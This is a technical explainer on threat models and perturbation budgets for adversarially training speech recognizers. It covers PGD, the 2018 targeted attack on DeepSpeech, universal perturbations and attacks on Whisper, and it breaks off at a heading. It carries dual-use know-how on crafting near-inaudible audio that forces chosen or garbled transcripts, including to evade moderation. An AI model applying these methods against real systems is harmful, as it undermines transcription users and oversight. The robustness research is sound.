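# Perturbation budgets and threat models for training robust speech recognizers

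## How adversarial training of a speech recognizer works and what the budget fixes

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, nowadays nearly always with a neural network. An attacker can make the network produce a wrong transcript by adding a quiet, carefully calculated signal to the recording, even though a listener notices little or nothing. This added signal is called the perturbation, written δ. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings, picked ten false transcripts for each, and got DeepSpeech, an open recognizer, to output the false transcript every time.

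Adversarial training is the most widely used defence that changes the network itself. The trainer repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right transcript anyway. This only makes sense if the perturbation δ is limited, because an attacker with no limit could replace the recording with a different sentence, and the "wrong" transcript would then be correct. This limit is the perturbation budget, and it must be chosen before training starts.

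### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of measurements of the microphone signal, called samples, taken 16,000 times a second in most speech work. Each sample is stored as a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767, but much software then divides it by 32,768 so that it lies between −1 and 1. A budget cannot be interpreted without knowing which scale it uses, since a limit of 0.001 on the −1 to 1 scale is about 33 on the integer scale.

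All the arithmetic from here on uses one invented clip. It lasts 10 seconds, so it has 160,000 samples. On the −1 to 1 scale, its loudest sample has size 0.4, and its root-mean-square (RMS) level, the square root of the average squared sample, is 0.05. The peak is far above the RMS level because speech has short peaks and many near-silent stretches.

Some researchers rescale the audio again. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, scale every recording so that its loudest sample reaches 1, then attack it. This would multiply the reference clip by 2.5, so a limit of 0.001 in their experiments amounts to 0.0004 at the clip's original level.

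DeepSpeech cuts the audio into 50 frames a second, or 500 for the reference clip, and converts each frame into a description of its frequency content. The network then outputs a probability for every letter, the space, and a "blank" symbol at each frame. To produce text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

Training needs a loss, a number that is low when the network gives the right answer. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which doesn't need labels showing where each letter falls in the audio. CTC adds up the probabilities of every frame sequence that reduces to the correct text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. Suppose a recording has only two frames, the correct text is "a", and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 in both frames. The sequences a-a,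 a-blank and blank-a all reduce to "a", with probabilities of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24. These sum to 0.84, so the loss is 0.17. If an attacker lowers the probability of "a" to 0.3 in both frames, the sum falls to 0.51 and the loss rises to 0.67.

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer, instead writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the audio and the earlier tokens. Its loss is token cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, averaged over positions. During training, it receives the correct earlier tokens at every position, even if it would have written different ones.

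Researchers measure what users care about with the word error rate (WER) rather than either loss. WER is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the true transcript. If the speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recognizer writes "turn of the kitchen lights now", there are two substitutions and one insertion over five words, so the WER is 60%. The number of insertions is unlimited, so WER can exceed 100%. In a Polish example from *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), a CTC recognizer under attack breaks three words into five malformed fragments, which gives five errors over three words, or 167%. Whisper instead exceeds 100% by falling into repetition loops.

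### Measuring the size of a perturbation

The two most common measures of the size of δ are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any sample in δ. The L2 norm, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, so it reflects total energy. The L2 norm of the reference clip is its RMS level times the square root of the number of samples, or 0.05 × 400 = 20.

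L-infinity and L2 bounds permit different perturbations. An L-infinity bound of 0.01 lets the attacker change every one of the 160,000 samples by up to 0.01, so the largest possible L2 norm is 0.01 × 400 = 4. An L2 bound of 2 permits a hiss with an RMS level of 0.005 across the whole clip, or a click that changes only 100 samples by 0.2 each, which is half the peak amplitude of the speech. The L2 norm also grows with length, as Olivier and Raj (2021) point out in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. A fixed L2 bound is therefore stricter for a long recording than for a short one, at least for noise spread evenly.

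Audio engineers compare levels in decibels. The difference between two amplitudes a and b is 20 × log10(a/b), so a factor of 2 is about 6 decibels, a factor of 10 is 20 and a factor of 100 is 40. The result depends heavily on which amplitudes are compared. If a perturbation is ±0.01 in every sample of the reference clip, the clip's peak is 40 times the perturbation's peak, a gap of 32 decibels. The clip's L2 norm is only 5 times the perturbation's, a gap of 14 decibels, which is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The two figures describe the same sound and differ by 18 decibels only because the clip's peak is eight times its RMS level.

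In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) treat noise at an SNR of 20 decibels as not disturbing a listener's comprehension and noise at 30 to 40 decibels as roughly imperceptible, though they warn that both thresholds are approximate.

### The training objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it for image classifiers, looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

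min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a recording, y its true transcript, L the loss, E the average over the training data and S the set of allowed perturbations. S is the budget, the only part of the formula that specifies which attacks the network should withstand. If training drives the worst-case loss close to zero for every recording, then no perturbation in S can do harm, but this guarantee does not extend to perturbations just outside S.

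Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in small steps.

The program starts with δ = 0 or with random values inside the budget. It runs the perturbed recording through the network, computes the loss, and backpropagates to get the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 160,000 samples would raise the loss. It then moves every sample a fixed distance α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters for an L-infinity budget, because the most damaging small change uses the full allowance on every sample, however little each one contributes. Next, the program projects δ back into the budget. For an L-infinity bound ε, it clips values above ε to ε and values below −ε to −ε. For an L2 bound, it scales the whole perturbation down until its norm fits. It then computes the gradient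 again at the new point, because the directions that raise the loss may have changed.

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.0025, if the gradient for one sample of the reference clip stays positive, that sample's perturbation rises to 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and then 0.01 over the first four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.0125, but clipping brings it back to 0.01. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the perturbation to 0.0075.

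The number of steps and their size have to be chosen together. Nafez and colleagues train with 10 steps of ε/4, and Prescott and colleagues attack with 100 steps of ε/40. In both cases the steps add up to 2.5ε, slightly more than the 2ε needed to carry a sample from one edge of the budget to the other.

Perturbations calculated to cause errors do far more damage than random noise within the same bound. On 1,000 recordings of read English, Prescott and colleagues measured a WER of 5.25% for the small "base" version of Whisper. Random noise within an L-infinity bound of 0.001 left it at 5.21%. PGD raised it to 38.46% within the same bound and to 95.52% at a bound of 0.02.

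For any given network, we don't know how close PGD gets to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods would rarely find a perturbation with a much higher loss. The evidence is weaker for a recognizer that outputs whole sentences, because the experiments used small images with one label each.

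### What the inner attack costs

Each PGD step takes a full forward and backward pass through the network. With K steps, each weight update needs K passes to build the perturbation and one more to compute the gradient for the weights, while ordinary training needs only one pass per update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) puts the computation at roughly K + 1 times that of normal training.

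Measured slowdowns are somewhat smaller than the formula predicts. In their image experiments, seven-step training took 5,418 minutes against 780 for normal training, a factor of 6.9 where the formula gives 8. For speech, Nafez and colleagues timed the medium-sized Whisper on one graphics card with about 30 hours of Polish audio. Normal fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) took 0.42 hours per pass through the data, and ten-step adversarial fine-tuning took 2.91 hours, a factor of 7 rather than 11. This is probably because an attack step can skip some of the work of a real update, such as computing and applying changes to the weights. At a factor of 7, a one-week training run would still take seven weeks.

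The obvious way to reduce computation is to use a single step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested this in *Fast is better than free* on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When they started from δ = 0 and took one step of size ε, the trained network classified 85% of clean images correctly but 0% of images under a PGD attack. Starting from a random point in the budget instead raised accuracy under the same attack to 44%, about as good as much slower methods. When they kept the random start but doubled the step to 2ε, accuracy under attack fell back to 0%.

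In both failures, the network trained only on the corners of the set S and learned to handle only those, because a full step from zero puts every pixel's change at exactly ε or −ε, and so does a step of 2ε from anywhere inside the budget. The budget a paper reports therefore doesn't fully describe what the network trained on, which also depends on the attack. Much of the early work on speech used single-step attacks. Olivier and Raj (2021) cite one such effort from 2018 and judge the method far less robust than PGD training.

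### Why transcripts are harder to protect than labels

An image classifier makes one decision per image, often among ten or a thousand labels, while Whisper chooses every token in a transcript from more than 50,000 candidates. A ten-second clip might hold 35 tokens. If each token had an independent 99% chance of surviving an attack, the whole transcript would survive only about 70% of the time. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because Whisper conditions each token on those before it, so one early mistake can spoil the rest.

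The number of possible transcripts also grows exponentially with length, so some defences that work for images fail for speech. One such defence adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the model's outputs. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so there was no majority.

Nafez and colleagues blame this breadth for the modest results of the standard method on speech. In their tests on four recognizers and three languages, ordinary adversarial fine-tuning still left an average WER of 42.8% under attack, compared with 20.3% on clean audio. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not rule out other causes, such as the small amount of training data (about 30 hours per language). The method also falls far short of its goal on images, where Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified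 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

### The rest of the threat model

A budget is only one part of a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call for a full threat model that covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For speech, it helps to divide capabilities into the budget and the route by which the altered sound reaches the recognizer.

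An attacker may want any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one chosen phrase (a targeted attack). Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks were usually uninteresting in audio, since turning "sentence" into "sentense" gains an attacker little. Nafez and colleagues reasonably disagree, because a speaker who wants to evade content moderation, keyword search or a compliance log only needs the transcript to be useless. Training against untargeted attacks also makes sense because a recognizer that gives the correct transcript for every δ in the budget cannot output the attacker's phrase for any of them, whereas one that resists a few chosen phrases may still produce garbage. An untargeted attack succeeds when the WER against the true transcript is high, while a targeted attack succeeds when the WER against the attacker's chosen phrase is low.

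A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker without the weights may still be able to query the recognizer many times and keep the changes that make its output worse, as in the genetic attack that Olivier and Raj tested in their 2022 paper. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a different model and hopes that it also works on the target. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and should test against adaptive attacks designed around it. Results can change a lot with the attacker's knowledge, even when the budget stays fixed. Prescott and colleagues passed audio through a neural codec (a learned compression program) before recognition. Medium compression looked best against an attacker who ignored the codec, but that advantage largely disappeared when the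 attacker could compute gradients through an approximation of the codec, within the same L-infinity bounds.

An attacker can deliver the sound digitally, as a file, or over the air, where a loudspeaker plays it and the room changes it before it reaches the microphone. The attacks by Carlini and Wagner and by Nafez and colleagues are both digital.

### Three budgets under one name

Papers often speak of "the" budget when there are three: the one used to generate perturbations in training, the one used in the test that produces the published WER, and the limits on a real attacker, which nobody chooses.

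The training and test budgets may differ on purpose. Nafez and colleagues allow louder perturbations in training than in testing, partly to make up for the weaker ten-step attack that training is limited to. The budgets may also differ in kind. *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains with an L-infinity bound of 0.01, but applies it to the network's internal representation of speech sounds rather than to the waveform, so the bound has no equivalent on the reference clip. The paper then tests on ordinary recordings from many sources, with no attacker present.

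The gap between the test and the real attacker is harder to close. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack outside the stated budget does not refute a defence, because the defender made no claim about such attacks. That rule is fair for judging papers, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within the budget. The attacker needs a sound that people will accept, which the norms measure badly. Flipping the sign of every sample in the reference clip makes no audible difference, yet the change has an L2 norm of 40, twice that of the clip itself. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) exploits the same weakness in the norms by altering acoustic features of the speech and resynthesizing the waveform from them, so the result does not resemble the original plus a small δ.

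Carlini and colleagues still defend norm bounds as a starting point because a system that fails against small bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, though a system that passes may still fail against them.

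## Peak loudness bounds and the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

One of the first budgets researchers tried on speech limited the loudest sample of the perturbation. For their 2018 attack, Carlini and Wagner took the idea from work on images, where most researchers already limited the largest change to any pixel, and restated it in decibels. Researchers still use the decibel measure and the fixed L-infinity bounds that go with it.

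### The peak-relative decibel

The definition has two lines:

dB(x) = max over i of 20 × log10(x_i)

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

The first line gives the level of a signal's loudest sample. The second subtracts the recording's level from the perturbation's. The result is negative when the perturbation has a lower peak than the speech, and more negative values mean quieter perturbations. The reference clip peaks at 0.4, so a perturbation that peaks at 0.04 is at −20 dB, and one that peaks at 0.004 is at −40 dB.

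Read literally, the formula fails on negative samples, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. If a clip's largest positive sample were 0.3 and its most negative sample −0.4, a program that skipped negative samples would underestimate the clip's peak by 2.5 dB. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) gives the formula with absolute values, which is surely what everyone means.

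### How the attack lowers its own limit

Carlini and Wagner looked for the quietest perturbation δ that makes DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase. The transcript either matches the phrase or doesn't, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow, so they replaced the exact-match requirement with the CTC loss for the chosen phrase. This loss falls smoothly as the phrase becomes more likely.

The peak caused a second problem. A penalty on the peak acts only on the single largest sample. Pushing that sample down makes another one the largest, and the search oscillates without settling. So they penalized the total energy of δ and turned the peak into a hard limit τ:

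minimize ‖δ‖² + c × CTC loss(x + δ, phrase), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

The constant c weights matching the target phrase against keeping the perturbation quiet. The search starts with a loose limit τ and runs until DeepSpeech outputs the phrase exactly. It then lowers τ and continues from the current perturbation, repeating this until it finds no solution under the current limit, and returns the last successful perturbation. The search takes up to 5,000 iterations.

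Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) rebuilt this loop in *WaveGuard* to test a detector of adversarial audio. Each time the attack succeeds, their program multiplies the allowed peak by 0.8, a reduction of about 2 dB. In attacks without the detector, the peak started at 500 on the 16-bit scale and ended at 81 on average (−45.3 dB relative to the speech), about what eight reductions would give.

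In attacks like the 2018 one on DeepSpeech, the perturbation's peak loudness is a result of the search, whereas the PGD attacks used for training search for the most damaging perturbation within a peak fixed beforehand. The two peaks are easy to confuse because researchers report both in the same units.

### What −31 dB describes

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteer recordings, and drew ten false phrases at random for each. They counted an attack as successful only when the output matched the phrase exactly. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with perturbations averaging −31 dB.

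The mean was −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −45 to −15 dB. On the reference clip, −45 dB is a peak of 0.0022, −31 dB is 0.011 and −15 dB is 0.071, so the peak at the loud end is about 32 times the peak at the quiet end. If the results are spread evenly around the mean, a defender who adopted −31 dB as a training budget would exclude about half of the attacks behind that mean.

Part of the spread comes from differences in the task. Each extra character in the target phrase raised the required distortion by about 0.1 dB. Making a clip transcribe as 50 characters a second, the most DeepSpeech can output, required a distortion of −18 dB. Making classical music transcribe as a chosen phrase required −20 dB and 20,000 iterations, while erasing speech altogether required less than −45 dB.

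The figure also depends on the attacker's skill. The CTC loss keeps falling as the attack strengthens letters that are already right. Carlini and Wagner therefore started from a finished CTC attack, recorded which symbol it had placed in each frame, and switched to a loss that drops to zero for any frame where the target symbol already leads. They also gave each frame its own weight, since some letters are harder to force than others. The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 dB, which cut the amplitude by more than half.

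The improvement holds only against greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in every frame. Against beam search, which compares many candidate transcripts, the output often got closer to the target phrase without matching it. This is probably because even if the phrase's symbols are slightly the most likely in each frame, another transcript can still score higher once the decoder adds up the probabilities of all the ways of producing each candidate.

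Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking, and later papers repeat the comparison. It makes the perturbation seem too quiet, because everyday sound levels are averages of energy, whereas −31 dB is the difference between two peak levels. The difference in average energy can be far smaller.

### Why this attack can't run inside training

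One attack took about an hour on a single NVIDIA 1080Ti graphics card. Running ten at once cut this to a few minutes per clip, although each clip still needed some tuning afterwards.

LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobook readings and the usual training corpus in this field, has 281,241 training recordings, according to *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021). Attacking each recording once would take one GPU 32 years at an hour per recording, or 3.2 years at six minutes. The actual time would be longer, because LibriSpeech recordings average about 12 seconds, compared with about five for Common Voice clips. A laboratory with a thousand GPUs could finish in a little over a day at the faster rate, but training makes many passes through the data, and each pass needs new perturbations because the network's weights have changed.

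Newer hardware helps, but not enough to make thousands of iterations practical. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* takes 50 steps and about 10 seconds per recording on a recent card. At that rate, one pass through LibriSpeech would take 33 days on one card. The attack runs a speech synthesizer at every step, so plain PGD should be faster.

A single step along the sign of the gradient takes very little computation, but it did not let Carlini and Wagner make DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first, then levelled off while the transcription was still far from that phrase. The single step could still cause arbitrary errors, the kind of attack adversarial training usually needs, but iterative attacks caused them with less distortion.

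Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) still used the long attack as a test in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, running it for 4,000 iterations on 100 recordings per model with an L-infinity limit. Two of their three versions of Whisper output the attacker's phrase for all 100 recordings, and the third did so for 92.

### Converting fixed bounds

A peak-relative limit allows larger perturbations in louder clips, while a fixed L-infinity bound is the same for every clip. Many papers state fixed bounds on the 16-bit scale, where common values are 100 and 400, or about 0.003 and 0.012 on the −1 to 1 scale.

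The SNR that a fixed bound guarantees depends on how loud the recording is. The loudest perturbation within a bound of 0.002 has every sample at ±0.002, so its RMS level is also 0.002. The reference clip's RMS level is 25 times higher, which guarantees an SNR of about 28 dB. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.01, perhaps recorded far from the microphone, the same bound guarantees only 14 dB.

| Bound (−1 to 1 scale) | 16-bit value | Peak-relative level, reference clip | Lowest SNR, reference clip | Lowest SNR, clip with RMS 0.01 |
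|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3 | −72 dB | 54 dB | 40 dB |
| 0.002 | 66 | −46 dB | 28 dB | 14 dB |
| 0.003 | 100 | −42 dB | 24 dB | 10 dB |
| 0.012 | 400 | −30 dB | 12 dB | −2 dB |
| 0.02 | 655 | −26 dB | 8 dB | −6 dB |

In the last two rows, the perturbation on the quiet clip can carry more energy than the speech.

When a corpus has uneven recording levels, adversarial training therefore gives quiet speakers the hardest perturbations, only because they were farther from the microphone. Many later researchers avoided this problem by setting the bound from a target SNR.

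### −30 dB is not 30 dB of SNR

The table's third and fourth columns differ by 18 dB in every row. A −30 dB peak on the reference clip allows samples of up to 0.0126. If the perturbation uses that allowance everywhere, its RMS level is 0.0126 too, and the SNR is 20 × log10(0.05/0.0126), or about 12 dB. The general relation is

SNR = −dB_x(δ) − 20 × log10(peak of x / RMS of x) + 20 × log10(peak of δ / RMS of δ)

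For the reference clip, the middle term is 18 dB. The last term is zero when every sample of the perturbation is at the limit, and PGD with sign steps comes fairly close to that. For random noise spread uniformly between the limits, the last term is 4.8 dB, which gives an SNR of about 17 dB. The two measures agree only when the perturbation has the same peak-to-RMS ratio as the speech.

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations probably fall in between, because their objective also penalizes energy. Converting their −31 dB figure into an SNR therefore requires the perturbations themselves.

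Prescott and colleagues measured how the size of the bound affects sound quality. Their recordings all peak at 1, so their fixed bounds are also peak-relative levels: 0.001 is −60 dB and 0.02 is −34 dB. They scored the audio with PESQ, a standard program that rates a processed recording against the original. Untouched audio scored 4.64, while recordings attacked through Whisper scored 4.12 at −60 dB and 1.59 at −34 dB. The drop to 1.59 is severe, even though −34 dB is nominally quieter than the 2018 mean, which Carlini and Wagner described as nearly inaudible. Random noise within the same −34 dB bound scored 1.63, so the loss of quality comes almost entirely from the size of the bound rather than the design of the attack.

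### What the peak leaves out

The peak level of a perturbation does not depend on how long it lasts. On the reference clip, a perturbation at −30 dB can be a single altered sample, with an SNR of 64 dB, or a hiss lasting the full ten seconds, with an SNR of 12 dB.

Listeners hear faint noise much more easily when nobody is talking, but a peak limit allows the same noise in a pause as during a loud vowel. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, therefore changed only the parts of a recording that contain speech. Their attack makes a spoken-dialogue model produce an endless reply, under a bound of 0.0001. It succeeded on 84% of recordings, whether the pauses were left clean or noise was allowed everywhere.

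A limit set relative to the recording's peak is also sensitive to brief loud sounds. If a door slam raises the reference clip's peak from 0.4 to 0.8, the limit lets the perturbation double in amplitude over the whole ten seconds, although the speech is no louder.

The peak-relative measure also ignores frequency, though people hear a tone at 3,000 Hz far better than a hum of the same amplitude at 50 Hz. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) prefer SNR for the related reason that the ear responds more to energy than to the size of single samples, but SNR ignores frequency too. *FAAG* (2022) uses the peak-relative measure to score a faster version of the 2018 attack, but warns that decibels make it hard to judge whether a listener would notice the perturbation.

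### One perturbation for every recording

Carlini and Wagner left open whether a single perturbation could cause errors on any recording, as researchers had already shown for images. An attacker could prepare such a universal perturbation in advance and play it, or add it to the audio, whenever someone speaks. A fixed bound is the natural budget here, since there is no particular recording whose peak or energy could set the limit.

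Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, built a universal perturbation against DeepSpeech. Their program goes through 5,000 training recordings. Whenever the current perturbation fails to spoil a recording, the program looks for a small addition that does, adds it and clips the sum to the bound. They counted a recording as spoiled when the number of character edits needed to turn the original transcript into the new one exceeded half the original's length.

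On unseen recordings, perturbations with a peak bound of 100 spoiled 56%, those with a bound of 200 spoiled 80%, and those with a bound of 300 spoiled 89%. At 400 the rate was 88%, so the extra loudness did not help. The average peak-relative level ranged from −42 dB at a bound of 100 to −30 dB at 400, almost exactly matching the reference clip. Random noise with the same peak was much less effective. The same perturbations also worked on WaveNet, a recognizer with a different design, but only 27% of the time at a bound of 150 and 63% at 400.

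The perturbation has a fixed length of 150,000 samples. On a longer recording the program pads it with zeros, which would leave the last 0.6 seconds of the reference clip untouched. Lu and colleagues found how much length can matter when they tried to force one chosen output on every recording with a four-second signal. They allowed peaks up to 32,768, effectively no limit, and in one test the perturbation's peak was twice as high as the speech's. An attention-based recognizer, which can look anywhere in the recording as it writes, output "thank you" almost every time, because its attention locked onto the perturbed opening and skipped the rest. A CTC recognizer never did. A third type, the RNN-transducer, could sometimes be made to output nothing at all, but much less often once the recording ran past four seconds. (They also tried placing the sound before the speech, which no limit on added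 noise describes.)

Universal attacks on newer recognizers have needed more noise. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) attributes this to universality itself, which still requires perturbations large enough to degrade the audio. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a universal perturbation against Whisper's "small" version and several speaker-identification models. The attack succeeded on every test recording for Whisper and on 60% to 84% for three commercial services. The SNR was about −7 dB, meaning the perturbation carried about five times the energy of the speech, and the audio received an automatic quality score of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the attack's success may have come simply from drowning out the speech. Sun and colleagues state that an L-infinity bound isn't enough to protect audio quality in this setting, and they added a penalty based on human hearing,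 but it changed the SNR by less than 0.1 dB.

### How researchers pick the number now

Fixed bounds remain common in 2026, but papers choose them in different ways. Cheng and colleagues use a single value, 0.0001, while Prescott and colleagues report five values from 0.0001 to 0.02 and leave the reader to choose. For its PGD baseline, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tries bounds from 0.001 to 0.02, discards any setting that scores below 2.5 on one of three automatic quality programs, and keeps the most damaging of the rest.

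For attacks on Whisper, Prescott and colleagues measured an average PESQ score of 2.85 at a bound of 0.005 and 2.16 at 0.01, so requiring an average of at least 2.5 would allow the first bound but not the second. They would first have made the reference clip 2.5 times louder, so those bounds amount to 0.002 and 0.004 at the clip's original volume. PESQ compares a recording with its original, while the other three programs judge the recording alone, so the same minimum score may allow a different bound with each program.

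## Signal-to-noise bounds and seven recognizers tested on one scale

A fixed L-infinity bound allows the same perturbation on a quiet clip as on a loud one, and a peak-relative limit depends on a single sample of the recording. A limit on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) avoids both problems, because it compares the energy of the whole recording with the energy of the whole perturbation:

SNR(δ, x) = 20 × log10(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

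The bars stand for the L2 norm, and a higher signal-to-noise ratio means a quieter perturbation. Xie and colleagues write 10 × log10 of the ratio of the squared norms, which gives the same number because squaring a ratio doubles its logarithm.

### From decibels to a radius

To turn an SNR into a budget, a researcher solves the formula for ‖δ‖. Dividing by 20 and taking powers of 10 gives ‖x‖ / ‖δ‖ = 10^(SNR/20), so the largest allowed norm is

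ε = ‖x‖ / 10^(SNR/20)

At 30 dB the divisor is 10^1.5, or 31.6. The reference clip has a norm of 20, so the radius is 20 / 31.6 = 0.63. A perturbation of that size over 160,000 samples has an RMS level of 0.63 / 400 = 0.0016, or about 52 on the 16-bit scale.

| SNR | L2 radius, reference clip | RMS level if spread evenly | Share of the speech energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 6.3 | 0.016 | 10% |
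| 20 dB | 2.0 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 30 dB | 0.63 | 0.0016 | 0.1% |
| 40 dB | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.01% |

In their 2022 comparison of seven recognizers, Olivier and Raj print the definition with the 20 inside the logarithm, as log10(20‖x‖/‖δ‖), which gives 2.8 instead of 30 for the perturbation above. The radius they print next is correct, and their program surely used it. Following the misprint at 30 dB would have limited δ to a norm of about 4 × 10^−28, so small that rounding would erase it when it was added to speech.

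Multiplying the recording and the perturbation by the same number doesn't change the SNR, so a reader needn't know which amplitude scale a paper used. Brief loud sounds also affect the SNR less than they affect the peak. The door slam that doubled the reference clip's peak, and with it the allowed perturbation, loosens an SNR limit by only 1.3 dB if it lasts 0.1 seconds at an RMS level of 0.3. A slam of that length and level adds 144 to the clip's energy of 400.

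### A cube inside a ball

An SNR can also set an L-infinity bound. For an SNR of 27 dB, Nafez and colleagues divide the clip's mean squared sample by 10^(27/10) and cap the magnitude of every sample of δ at the square root of the result, which is 0.0022 for the reference clip. At 30 dB the cap would be 0.0016, the RMS level computed above.

If no sample exceeds 0.0016 in magnitude, the RMS level can't exceed it either, so the L2 norm is at most 0.63. Every perturbation under the cap therefore also satisfies the L2 limit. The perturbations under the cap form a cube inside the L2 ball that touches the ball's surface only at the corners, where every sample is at its limit.

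The ball contains many perturbations that the cube excludes. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.63 can put all of it into 0.1 seconds, or 1,600 samples. The RMS level there is 0.63 / 40 = 0.016, so the local SNR is 10 dB if the speech at that moment has average loudness. In a pause with a background level of 0.002, it is −18 dB. The attacker could even change one sample by 0.63, a click one and a half times as high as the loudest speech sample, and the SNR for the clip would still be 30 dB. (Segmental SNR, which averages over short frames, catches some of this.)

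Under an L2 bound, PGD moves each sample in proportion to its gradient instead of by a fixed step, so a sample with ten times the gradient gets ten times the change. The perturbation's energy therefore tends to collect where the recognizer is most sensitive.

Adding ten seconds of digital silence to the reference clip leaves its norm at 20, so the L2 radius stays at 0.63 and the attacker may put the perturbation in the silent half. The RMS level falls from 0.05 to 0.035, which lowers the cap from 0.0016 to 0.0011. Trimming pauses before an attack therefore tightens the L2 budget and loosens the cap, although the speech is the same.

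The figure also depends on which stretch of audio the researcher measures. Xie and colleagues perturb a three-second window and set the noise 20 dB below the speech in that window. On the reference clip, if the window is as loud as the rest, the same noise is 25 dB below the whole recording.

Their attack is meant to run while someone is speaking, so the attacker can't measure the energy of words the speaker hasn't said yet. Xie and colleagues estimated it from the preceding three seconds, which shifted the SNR by 1.3 dB in the median case and 3.4 dB at the 90th percentile. These errors are small next to a 20 dB budget, but a live attacker can only approximate a target SNR, whereas the published results use the exact energy.

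### One package, seven models

Before 2022, most papers on attacks tested one or two older recognizers, often DeepSpeech, so it was hard to tell whether a result came from the attack or the model. Olivier and Raj released robust_speech, a software package that runs many attacks on many models, and used it to test seven recognizers, all trained on LibriSpeech.

Two of the seven recognizers were encoder-decoders, which convert audio into an internal representation and write the transcript from it piece by piece, as Whisper does. One used LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and the other used Transformers, the design behind most current models. Olivier and Raj made two more models by removing each decoder and running the encoder alone with CTC. The other three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which is pretrained on unlabelled speech: a base model fine-tuned on 100 hours of transcribed audio,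 the same model fine-tuned on 960 hours, and a larger one fine-tuned on 960 hours. On clean audio, the seven models' WER ranged from 2.9% to 6.3%.

The main experiment used untargeted PGD with 100 steps. For each SNR, the program computed an L2 radius for every recording, attacked the recording within that radius, and measured the WER over the test set. The plot of WER against SNR starts near the clean WER at high SNR and rises as the noise gets louder. The L-infinity version used a directly set bound, and its results were plotted on the same SNR axis.

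The order of the models was nearly the same under both norms. Transformers had lower WERs than LSTMs, and encoder-decoders had lower WERs than CTC models. The exception was the Transformer encoder with CTC, which did relatively better against L-infinity attacks than against L2 attacks.

In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) attacked WavLM, a newer Microsoft model similar to wav2vec 2.0, on 918 LibriSpeech recordings with 300 steps of L2 PGD. They also added ordinary sounds. The clean WER was 4%, and the table gives the increase in percentage points.

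| Target SNR | PGD on the CTC loss | PGD on the internal representation | Gaussian noise | Babble | One competing talker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 84 | 94 | 4 | 72 | 100 |
| 10 dB | 46 | 83 | 4 | 11 | 46 |
| 20 dB | 20 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 dB | 8 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 dB | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two PGD columns use the same model, L2 radius and number of steps. One attack raises the CTC loss of the correct transcript. The other ignores the transcript and pushes the network's final internal representation as far as it can from the clean one. At 20 dB the second did more than twice the damage, so an evaluator who ran only the first would have drawn a much more flattering curve. (The paper's tables for wav2vec 2.0 contradict each other about which attack was stronger, so the WavLM figures are safer to use.)

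### Rankings that reverse

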